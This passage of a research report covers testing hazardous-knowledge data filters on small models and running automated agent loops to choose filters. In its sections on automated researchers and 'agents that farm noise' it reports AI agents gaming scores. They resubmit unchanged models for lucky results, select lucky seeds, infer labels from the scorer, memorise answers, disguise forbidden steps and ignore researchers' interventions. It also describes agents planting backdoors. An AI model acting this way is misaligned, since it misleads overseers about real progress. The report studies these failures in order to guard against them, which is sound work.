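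Tests on small models are most likely to mislead when used to choose a filter's threshold. In the same study, filters that removed more tokens did more damage to non-medical knowledge at every size tested, but in large enough models they came closer to the best combination of high medical loss and low non-medical loss. Small models need more examples than large ones to learn harmless subjects from the remaining text, so tests on them overstate the harm an aggressive filter would do to a large model. A developer who picked the threshold with the best balance at 61 million parameters would probably filter too little for a large model.

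Quality filtering can introduce an error in the opposite direction. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, low-quality web pages hurt small models but eventually helped large ones, and unfiltered text overtook filtered text earlier in training as models grew. If a hazard filter also removes many low-quality pages, it could raise general scores in a small model and lower them in a large one. Comparing the filter with random removal of the same number of pages of similar quality would help separate the effect of removing hazardous content from the effect of removing low-quality pages.

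### Confirming the choice on larger models

König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models alone can't establish whether their results hold at a larger scale. Such experiments can show only that a filter caused a difference in the small models and, with enough runs, that the difference isn't noise. If filters rank the same way from 60 to 500 million parameters, it is more plausible that they rank that way at 7 billion, but the ranking could still reverse above the largest size tested.

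Two filters change order if the one that trails at the small size gains on the other by more than the original gap by the time they reach the large size. A wide lead that is stable or growing across several sizes is therefore better evidence than a narrow lead at a single size. Developers could use small runs to discard filters that are far behind, then train the two or three closest competitors at a size where the control scores well above the floor. A run at ten times the size takes about 100 times the compute, so this is practical only for a short list.

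Even a large run may not show which of two good filters is better. At 6.9 billion parameters, the term-list and mixed filters of O'Brien and colleagues nearly tied on hazardous knowledge. In the final portion of the training data, the term-list filter removed 9.4% of documents and the mixed filter 5.0%. When two filters are this close, the developer can reasonably choose the one that removes less useful text.

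## What automated research loops do with a weak or noisy score

Comparing 100 filters means training and testing 100 small models, and AI agents can now do most of that work. In an automated research loop, agents propose a change, run the experiment, read a score, keep whatever scores best and repeat. The programmer Andrej Karpathy introduced a well-known version called AutoResearch, a 630-line script. In AutoResearch, a language model edits a training script, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the edit if a score on held-out data improves (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *AutoResearch at Production Scale*).

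Filter design looks well suited to such a loop. An agent could vary many parts of the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, including the term list, the number of listed terms a document must contain to be sent to the classifier, and the classifier's training examples and threshold. Each experiment produces a numerical score. A model with 61 million parameters takes about 20 minutes to train on one modern processor, so a loop could try 100 filters in a day and a half.

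Agents already run loops of this kind on training data. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent writes a program that selects documents from a large pool. The system then trains a proxy model on the selection with fixed settings, tests it, and returns the score to the agent with a summary of earlier attempts. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that agents took only a few iterations to match human-designed ways of choosing training data, and that they beat the strongest existing filter on a pretraining task with images and captions.

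Those loops look for data that improves a model. No published loop seems to have tried to filter out hazardous knowledge. *EvoMU* (2026) covers a related subject, but it applies evolutionary search to unlearning, which acts on a model that is already trained. The evidence on how a filtering loop would behave therefore comes partly from arithmetic and partly from analogy with loops built for other tasks.

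### The best of 100 useless filters

Suppose a loop tries 100 filters that have no effect on hazardous knowledge, and the small models are all guessing. Every model's true score is then 25%. On the 868 cleaned WMDP questions, each score has a standard error of 1.47 points, so the lowest of 100 such scores will be well below the average. If the errors are independent and roughly normal,

expected lowest score = 25% − *κ* × 1.47 points

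Here *κ* is the expected value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *K* is the number of filters. It is 1.03 for 4 filters, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The best of the 100 useless filters will therefore score about 3.7 points below chance, at 21.3%, and a loop that keeps the lowest score will adopt it. A guessing model scores that low only about 0.6% of the time, so an agent that ignored the other 99 attempts could report the result as statistically significant.

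The table shows how many percentage points below chance the best useless filter should score on tests of different lengths. The longest test has as many questions as the public release of WMDP.

| Filters tried | 200 questions | 868 questions | 3,668 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The models may not guess independently, since they all answer the same questions. If Wang's rule for paired questions holds, about half the variance is common to all the models and does not affect how the filters rank. The best filter would then score about 2.6 points below the average of the others instead of 3.7. That is still more than the 2 points by which a control scoring 27% exceeds chance.

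Even if no filter did anything, a chart of the loop's best score would show improvement. The second filter has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. These chances add up to 4.2 by the hundredth filter, so the best score would improve about four times.

When many filters are compared on a noisy score, a useless one can easily score lower than a good one. Suppose the control scores 27%, 99 filters do nothing and one removes all the hazardous knowledge. The perfect filter gets the lowest score only about 13% of the time if the models' errors are independent, and about 28% of the time if half the variance is shared. If the choice were between the perfect filter and just one useless filter, the same test would still do much better than chance.

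A lucky winner also makes it harder for better filters to replace it. Once a useless filter holds the record at 21.3%, a perfect filter with a true score of 25% has less than a 1% chance of beating it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible mechanism lock-in. In their experiments, the measured gains from changes that replaced an earlier winner were less inflated than their model predicted for a fresh set of questions. This is consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause.

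The same statistics show when a loop can be trusted. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

real share = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and *e* is that of the random errors. With 2 points of headroom, filters can't differ much, so *s* might be 0.5 points. The best of 100 filters would then seem to beat the average by 3.9 points, of which 0.4 would be real. With the same loop and test, a control that scores 43% leaves room for much larger differences. If *s* were 3 points, the best filter would seem to lead by 8.5 points, of which 6.6 would be real.

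### Lower scores for the wrong reasons

A filter can reliably lower the score and still be a failure, because the simplest way to make a model worse at questions about viruses is to make it worse at everything. A filter that removed most scientific text, or left only badly damaged documents, could lower the score from the control's 43% to 25%. That 18-point drop is about twice what the mixed filter of O'Brien and colleagues achieved, so a loop that scored filters only on the hazardous questions would select the destructive filter.

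A test of general knowledge such as MMLU should catch a filter that removes too much, but small models score near the floor there too. Even the 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained did little better than guessing on MMLU. A proxy at that level has almost no score to lose, so a filter that destroys general knowledge would pass.

Short tests miss a lot of damage even in models that score well above chance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Claude agents searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three general tests fell entirely below the original model's. Because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to fail. All ten winning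 methods passed, but all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

The same study shows how automated search finds the easiest way to a good score. In two larger runs, another AI model rated how harmful the trained models' answers were. A model that produces only babble is rated harmless, so the researchers added a check for coherence. They also rejected models that refused more harmless requests than the original did. In one run, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap to a perfect score but failed because it had become too ready to refuse. The best submission that passed closed 22%. An overly broad filter is a similar shortcut, since it removes the hazard by removing the useful biology around it.

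Dividing the drop in score by the percentage of documents removed would penalise broad filters, but it makes the floor effect worse. If a useless filter removes 0.1% of documents and the model scores 1.5 points lower by chance, the filter gets 15 points per percent removed. A filter that removes 5% of documents and causes a real drop of 2 points gets 0.4.

The other false success comes from the format of the test. A model can know a subject but lack the skill of answering multiple-choice questions, which is why Rathi and Radford first fine-tuned their largest models on general questions. A filter that happened to remove quizzes, textbook exercises and other pages with lettered answers could lower the WMDP score to chance while leaving every hazardous document in place.

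MMLU uses the same format as the hazardous-knowledge test, so its score would also fall if the control model scored above chance to begin with. Loss on ordinary text would barely change, so a loop that used it to check for general damage would record a large fall in hazardous knowledge and almost no damage. Measuring hazardous knowledge by loss avoids this problem, but filters that only remove technical vocabulary would then score well.

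### Progress on the score without progress on the task

Hu and Tang measured how far a loop's own score can differ from true performance. In their main experiments, Qwen language models rewrote the instructions they followed when sorting questions or doing school mathematics. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of questions that stayed the same in every round. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

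When the loop used 16 questions, its score after up to 20 rounds was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

The loops did worst when there was little left to gain. When loops with 16 questions started from instructions that were already good, they reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, on mathematics problems that the model already solved 95% of the time. With 16 questions to select on, GEPA reported a gain of 6.2 points for instructions that were actually 0.9 points worse. This is a ceiling effect, the opposite of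 the floor effect in filter tests. In both cases, real differences are tiny, so most of what the loop can select is error.

A test with 868 questions is much less noisy than one with 16, but when the score has only 2 points of room to move, the loop still gets mostly noise.

Agents that write machine-learning code have the same difficulty. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. Choosing each final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had evidently passed over better entries by relying on the validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes this to agents gaming scores they reported themselves, and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner.

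### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has published two large studies of agents that try to improve a score on a safety problem. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

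gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

The researchers chose the models partly to avoid a floor effect. They wanted a weak model that did better than guessing and a wide gap between it and the strong model. Both also had to be small enough to fine-tune in less than two hours. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

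In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about which chat answers people prefer. The agents, which shared findings and code in a forum, recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

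The success did not carry over to a production model. When the team tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one method and suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on. A filter that scores best on a 61-million-parameter proxy could likewise depend on something peculiar to small models.

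The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were meant to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels.
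- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Seed selection would be especially easy in a filtering loop. Retraining a model on the same filtered text with another seed changes its guesses, so 100 attempts with one useless filter can produce the same 3.7-point success as 100 different filters. A loop could also remove only the documents that answer WMDP's questions and leave the rest of the subject in the training data. The score would fall to chance, but the model would still learn most of the hazardous material.

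In the second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, including deception, made-up facts and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They wrote programs that trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate system scored it on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. The best method for each problem closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents didn't know about.

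The researchers later searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which they found it. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that it was the rational thing to do. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

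These results are good evidence that loops can work when a score has room to change. The researchers used a test only if the original model scored above 5% and below 90%, because a score near zero might mean the model lacked the ability. Many real improvements were large, so luck could have little effect on who won. Near the floor, an agent can improve its score only by luck, so its best strategy would be to keep resubmitting.

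Even with this much headroom, the top of the leaderboard may have been partly noise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. On two problems, they had an AI auditor question models trained with methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle. On hidden instructions, 5.3 of the 5.7 points of improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. They audited only four methods per problem and offer several other explanations, including a limit on how safe such small models can become.

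Scoring on a single test gave much worse results. The researchers had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, and scored each team on a different test. Every team improved on its own test, but the average change from the untrained model was close to zero on the tests it had not used. A filtering loop scored only on WMDP would also be optimizing for a single test.

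### Agents that farm noise

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation, described three runs in August 2026 that show what agents do when they realise a score is noisy. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for hours on a task and submitted their results to a leaderboard scored on a hidden test. The researchers could pause a copy of an agent's conversation and ask what it was trying to do.

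The first task was to teach a model invented combinations of concepts, such as the colour red with a dog and a triangle, without making it incoherent. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the paused conversations showed that one agent had decided the hidden score was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to try for a lucky result. Another had stopped its own work to copy a competitor.

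In a more open-ended run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers, and a language model graded each draft. The agents soon worked out how the grader behaved and concluded that its scores were noisy. They kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

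The researchers intervened and asked for better research, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model produced much the same behaviour. One agent began collecting real data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but went back to trying to maximise the score when it lost first place.

Open-ended writing judged by a language model is very different from filter testing, and three runs can't show how common such behaviour is. But the situation near the floor would be similar, because repeating an experiment takes little compute, scores vary at random, and the luckiest attempt ranks highest on the leaderboard.

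### Agents that notice a bad measure

The researchers considered the remaining Arcadia Impact run by far the most successful of the three, even though its score reached the maximum almost at once. The agents had to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive later fine-tuning. After the score reached its maximum, they built harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoors survive random fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents again concluded that the score was saturated and built harder tests. The researchers think the agents were free to pursue the task's intended goal because they could no longer raise the score.

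Other signs suggest that agents can question a measure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had an agent improve the mix of training data for models that process images and text. The agent ran experiments to challenge the company's earlier findings and uncovered flaws in the benchmarks.

Agents also seem to overfit little when the score is precise. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed models for eight tasks, such as recognising images and predicting text, for up to several hundred iterations. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples, and scores on them stayed close to scores on data the agents never used. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, which suggests that they were choosing between methods with clearly different results.

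Overfitting appeared when the researchers encouraged it. They gave agents the validation examples, told them to maximise the score at all costs and, for several tasks, shrank the validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

A filter test near chance lacks precision. In the experiment where agents learned only whether they had improved, validation and unseen scores differed by up to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks. That difference hardly matters when methods differ by much more, but it is nearly the entire margin above chance for a control that scores 27%.

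Other agents have kept relying on a flawed score. Chandran and colleagues ran loops at Amazon that sorted books into nested groups, with a score for how similar the books in each group were. The agent found that making more, smaller groups raised the score, even though groups at the deepest levels ended up with a single book each. The team had to add limits and further measures. In one run, the agent made five consecutive changes to an earlier design, and each moved the score by at most 0.008 in either direction.

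Whether agents notice that a score is uninformative may depend on why it is uninformative. In the backdoor run, the score had reached its maximum, so there was no higher score to chase. Filters tested near chance would instead score from about 21% to 29%, so there would always be a leader and occasionally a new record. This is closer to the runs in which agents exploited noise. Noticing the problem may not be enough, either. The agent that correctly called its score noise-dominated used that diagnosis to look for a lucky result.

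## Setting rules for a loop that tests filters on small models

When small models score near the floor, the easiest way to top a leaderboard is to repeat a useless experiment until it scores well by chance, and some agents have discovered this. A developer who runs a filtering loop therefore needs rules that the software enforces regardless of how the agents interpret the score. Someone judging a loop's results can ask which of these rules it followed.

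The six rules in the table combine findings on small models with practices from loops built for other tasks. Nobody seems to have tested the rules together, or in a loop that removes hazardous knowledge.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Give no score when the control lacks headroom | Statistical reasoning; Anthropic's second study of automated researchers set a similar limit |
| Include a filter known to work and a random deletion of equal size | Reasoning only |
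| Require loss, answer probability and recovery cost to agree | Experiments in which such measures disagreed |
| Charge for damage to neighbouring subjects | Experiments show the damage, but the size of the charge is a judgement |
| Rescore winners on fresh seeds and hidden questions | Practice in loops for other tasks |
| Promote a few filters to a larger size before believing the result | Loops for other tasks in which choices or scores failed to carry over |

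### Fixing the score before the first run

Agents should be able to edit only the filter. Hugging Face froze the training and scoring code in its data-mixture loop, and the software halted the loop if a frozen file changed. The agent still noticed that an annotation program was not frozen and added a feature to it. That change was harmless, but in a filtering loop an overlooked file might contain the random seed or the test questions.

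Keeping information out of reach is safer than telling agents not to use it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had agents write software that identifies which Quran verses a person has recited. One agent read a competitor's unfinished solution through a shared version history. The researchers then gave every run a fresh copy of the project that contained no trace of other runs and none of the hidden test data.

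The developer should also choose the formula for the overall score in advance. Hugging Face let its agent devise one, and the agent changed it several times. The eleventh of the agent's 19 models ranked first under its final formula but fifth under the company's own average. When filtered models score near chance, the choice of formula could easily decide which filter wins.

### Refusing to score without headroom

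The loop starts by training at least three unfiltered controls with different seeds. For each measure, the software compares the headroom with the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. Headroom of three times that difference is a reasonable minimum, because the test could then detect a filter that removes a third of the knowledge. If the headroom is smaller, the software should report "no result" instead of a number, so that agents have nothing to maximise. The developer can then try a larger model or a subject that is easier to learn.

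The developer needs to check each measure for floor effects at each model size, because loss can respond to filtering in models too small for other tests, as it did in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Loss has no fixed chance level, so the developer can use the loss of a model trained on very thoroughly filtered data as the floor.

Faulty grading can also distort the comparison. Hugging Face's agent spent several experiments reacting to odd results on a science exam before it read the grading code. The code accepted a correct letter followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected it if the explanation came after a blank line. One of the agent's models had scored 64.6% against the baseline's 69.2%. After the company fixed the grading, the model scored 77.6% and the baseline 76.0%. Reading a sample of the control's answers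 that were marked wrong before the loop starts would catch many such errors.

### Adding a working filter and a random deletion

Even with enough headroom, a bug could leave the documents a filter flagged in the training data and make every filter look useless. The loop should therefore include a filter that worked in earlier experiments. If this filter also seems to do nothing, the fault is probably in the experiment.

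In medicine, a good choice is the token filter of Rathi and Radford that replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. They found that models took longer to recover from this filter than from document filtering, and Glarou and Jaggi found the same, so a working loop should rank the token filter above document filtering. The size of the difference is less certain. Rathi and Radford measured a nearly ninefold difference at 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi, who used different thresholds and training methods, measured a 2.2-fold difference at 1.03 billion and only 1.3-fold at 113 million.

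Random deletion tests whether the choice of documents matters. If a filter removes 5% of the tokens, the developer also trains a model on text with a random 5% removed. When there is more text than the model needs, this amounts to drawing another sample of the same text, and the result shows how much scores vary by chance. When text is scarce and the model has to train on what remains more than once, the result also includes the effect of repetition. In both cases, the developer should attribute to the filter only the change in scores beyond what random deletion produces.

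A separate random deletion for every filter would double the compute, but a few of different sizes should be enough. They should remove text from the same kinds of source as the filters do, so that a model's unfamiliarity with a format isn't counted as removal of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their mixed filter by replacing the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but had been cleared by the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

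### Requiring three measures to agree

Glarou and Jaggi's experiments show how badly a single measure can rank methods. Their method, DETER, interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They compared it with filtering alone and with the unlearning method RMU applied to a model trained on filtered data. The table gives their results for models with 521 million parameters.

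| Method | Rise in loss on correct medical answers | Fine-tuning needed, relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1 |
| Token filtering | 2.61 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.10 | 1.4 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 4.79 | 13.5 |

An agent that ranked these methods by loss would choose RMU, although its effect wears off almost ten times sooner than DETER's. The team pretrained each model only once, but the seed is unlikely to explain such a large difference in recovery.

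The amount of retraining needed to recover removed knowledge can also be misleading when used alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rescaling some of a model's parameters can slow retraining without changing the model's outputs or excluding any more data. A filter can't rescale parameters directly, but slow recovery still doesn't prove that more knowledge is missing.

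One way to combine the measures is to express each result as a share of what the working filter achieves:

effect = (candidate − random deletion) / (working filter − random deletion)

The candidate's score is the lowest of its three effects. If these are 0.9 for loss, 0.8 for answer probability and 0.3 for difficulty of recovery, the score is 0.3. An average would let a large rise in loss offset a quick recovery. The division is safe only if the working filter clearly differs from the random deletion. Answer probability also has a floor, so once the working filter reaches 25%, that measure should serve only as a pass-or-fail test for candidates.

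All three measures come from the same trained model, so a lucky seed can improve all of them at once. Agreement among them therefore can't replace a second training run.

### Charging for damage to neighbouring subjects

In another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a check on general text missed severe damage to performance on biology text. They tested two versions of DETER in models with 224 million parameters. In one, the suppression steps and ordinary training shared the running averages that the training software uses to adjust its updates, and in the other, each had its own. The shared version raised the loss on medical text by 25.2, compared with 8.1 for the separate version, and both raised the loss on general text by only 0.09. An agent that looked only at these figures would choose the shared version. But that version raised the loss on biology text by 54.1, compared with 2.0 for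 the separate version, and the model recovered its medical knowledge sooner.

The loop should therefore measure damage on the closest subject that the model is meant to keep. The developer sets the largest acceptable rise in loss on that subject, disqualifies filters that exceed it, and charges the others in proportion:

net score = lowest effect − *λ* × (rise in loss / largest acceptable rise)

Here *λ* is how much removal the developer would give up to avoid the largest acceptable damage. No experiment can determine it, so the developer should choose its value before seeing any results. The limit on damage should be looser for small models, because Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering does less damage to larger models.

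### Rescoring the winners

A false winner does lasting harm if later experiments build on it. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, calls this "champion pollution". The system estimates the noise from pairs of runs that differ only in their seeds. It immediately accepts improvements larger than the noise and repeats smaller ones with a second seed. One repeat is a weak check. If the champion's recorded score is accurate, a change with no effect that beat it once has about an even chance of beating it again.

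Other loops add a stricter check at the end. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) measures the noise by repeating identical runs, then scores its winner once on a separate test set. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) retrains the winner with fresh seeds, requires it to beat the noise by a fixed margin, and prunes its individual edits. Pruning would be useful for filters too. If a winning filter combines a better classifier with a rule that removes quizzes, testing it without the rule shows whether the filter only made the model worse at exams.

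A filtering loop should retrain each finalist with at least two new seeds and ignore the score that made it a finalist, since that score is probably inflated. It should also hold back some test questions. Askarbekuly and colleagues first let agents see every test item and, after a mistake, the expected answer. In each run, OpenAI's Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse identifiers directly into its program, many of them memorised answers. The researchers then added a hidden test, told the agents about it, stopped showing expected answers and isolated the runs. Codex no longer memorised any answers, though the study can't show which of the four changes mattered most.

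Adding questions doesn't reduce the variation in scores between saved versions of the same model. On the science exam, Hugging Face's agent found that this variation was about five times what the sampling of questions could explain. The agent then averaged the last three versions, which a filtering loop can do without extra training.

### Promoting a few filters to a larger size

A small model's score is useful only while it predicts the large model's results, and a loop can optimize the score until it no longer predicts them. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon loop that improved a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition. Each round had eight agents, one of which reran the baseline to measure noise. The loop compared its internal score with the competition's leaderboard after every round.

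| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, agents raised the internal score to a record, mainly by improving the model on equation puzzles, its weakest category, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When agents gave the puzzles less weight, the model got worse at them but did no worse on the leaderboard. The coordinating agent then asked for changes that would help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. The fourth round produced the loop's best result, one point behind the leader.

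This is a single campaign, and a gain of 0.01 could be noise. The problem could be detected only because the loop had an outside score to compare with its own. For a filtering loop, larger models provide that outside score. They should not be used in the routine search, because agents that see their results after every round can start optimising for those too.

*MLE Agents* (2026) describes a loop that improved the ranking models in a recommendation system and kept 15 of 107 changes. The loop's score gave too much weight to results that were trivial to predict, and the improvements did not reliably carry over to live use.

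The effect of a training choice can also reverse between model sizes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers for ten weeks. When the agent moved from models with 5.8 million parameters to models with 22 million, the effects of three training choices changed sign. Blending pairs of training images, for example, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the small model but raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. The task also changed, from 10 image categories to 100, so size may not be the cause.

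The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that loops record the conditions in which each choice won and automatically recheck the most important choices when those conditions change. In a filtering loop, the threshold most needs this recheck because the best threshold seems to depend on model size.

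Work on simulated experiments suggests how to train agents when only a few real experiments can be run. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained research agents on a language model's predictions of experiment results, and ran real experiments for only about 10% of the groups of attempts. The table shows how their 4-billion-parameter agent did in machine-learning competitions it had not trained on.

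| Source of results during training | Average leaderboard percentile | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Real experiments only | 15.2 | 883 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 |
| Both, without correction | 13.5 | – |
| Both, with real results correcting the predictions | 16.4 | 286 |

The real results helped most when the team used them to correct the predictions. Part of the correction was a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. Because the curve never slopes downwards, it can correct the size of a filter's effect but can't reverse the order of two filters. A filtering loop needs its larger runs mainly to find such reversals, so it should test one or two randomly chosen losers at the larger size along with the winners. If a loser overtakes a winner by more than the noise, the small models are not ranking filters reliably, and the developer should move the search to a larger size.

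### An example with 40 filters

Suppose agents propose 40 ways of filtering medicine out of the training text. The compute figures below come from the standard formula at 20 tokens per parameter, and the other numbers are illustrative.

The developer first trains three controls with 61 million parameters. Their average normalised probability of the correct exam answer is 25.4%, 0.4 points above chance, so the software reports no result. At 113 million parameters, the controls average 28.0% and vary by 0.3 points between seeds. The smallest detectable difference between one candidate and the average of three random deletions is about 1 point, so the controls' 3-point margin above chance is just enough.

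The random deletions average 27.9% and the working filter 25.5%, a difference of 2.4 points. To pass, a candidate must score at least 0.7 points (two standard errors) below the random deletions. A filter half as strong as the working one passes about 93% of the time, and a useless one about 2%. The threshold can be this lenient because the finalists go through another test.

| Step | Parameters | New runs | Filters left | Compute in 61-million runs |
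|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls without enough headroom | 61 million | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| Controls, working filter and random deletions | 113 million | 9 | 40 | 31 |
| Agreement between the three measures | 113 million | 40 | 13 | 137 |
| Limit on damage to biology | 113 million | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Two fresh seeds and hidden questions | 113 million | 18 | 5 | 62 |
| First promotion | 521 million | 8 | 2 | 584 |
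| Second promotion | 1.8 billion | 4 | 1 | 3,483 |

Of the 40 filters, 22 raise the loss on medical text by more than the random deletions do. Seven of these remove mainly technical terms and don't lower the probability of correct answers, and two more fail the test of how much training it takes to recover the removed knowledge. Four of the remaining 13 harm the model's performance on biology too much. After retraining with fresh seeds, another four no longer beat the random deletions.

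The developer promotes the best three of the five survivors and one randomly chosen loser to runs at 521 million parameters. The other four runs at that size are two unfiltered controls, the working filter and a random deletion. One finalist falls behind the working filter. The loser stays well behind all three finalists, so there is no sign that the ranking reverses, though one loser is weak evidence.

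At 1.8 billion parameters, the control scores 40% on the medical exam, while the working filter and both finalists leave the model at chance. Because the exam can't separate the finalists, the developer compares them on loss and on how hard the removed knowledge is to recover. The stricter finalist has a lowest effect of 1.6 and raises the loss on biology by 0.02, while the lighter one has a lowest effect of 1.2 and raises it by 0.01. With a limit of 0.03 on the rise in biology loss and a penalty weight *λ* of 0.5, their net scores are 1.27 and 1.03. The developer therefore chooses the stricter one to try on hazardous text.

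The whole search takes as much compute as about 4,300 runs at 61 million parameters, or roughly 1,400 hours on one modern processor. The last four runs use 81% of that compute. Testing all 40 filters at 1.8 billion parameters, along with one control and the working filter, would take as much compute as about 36,600 runs at 61 million parameters.

### Problems the rules cannot fix

A filter and its test can miss the same material. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to choose the documents to remove and to label some of the test text. If such a classifier misses a branch of medicine, the filter leaves documents on that branch in the training data and the test doesn't cover them. Test sets from other sources help, as they did for Glarou and Jaggi, but they may have gaps too.

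The rules can also pick the best of 40 filters when none is good enough. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained without text about the programming language Rust was then trained on unfiltered text. It closed half its gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, while a model trained on unfiltered text from the start had needed 450 million to reach the same accuracy. Before this extra training, 17.6% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% of the unfiltered model's. After 500 million tokens, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. General training had evidently prepared the filtered model to learn the missing subject quickly. A ranking of filters does not show whether a model would learn a removed subject fast enough to be dangerous.

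The most serious problem is that results in medicine may not carry over to weapons-related biology, the real target. A filter could pass all six rules in medicine and still be the wrong choice for the target. More seeds, hidden medical questions and larger medical models would make the medical results more precise, but they wouldn't show whether those results carry over.

Only a comparison of the two best methods on the hazardous subject itself would settle the matter. The term-list filter of O'Brien and colleagues could serve as the working filter in that comparison, which would need four runs (a control, the working filter and the two methods). At 6.9 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, those runs would take about 12 times the compute of the whole search in the example.
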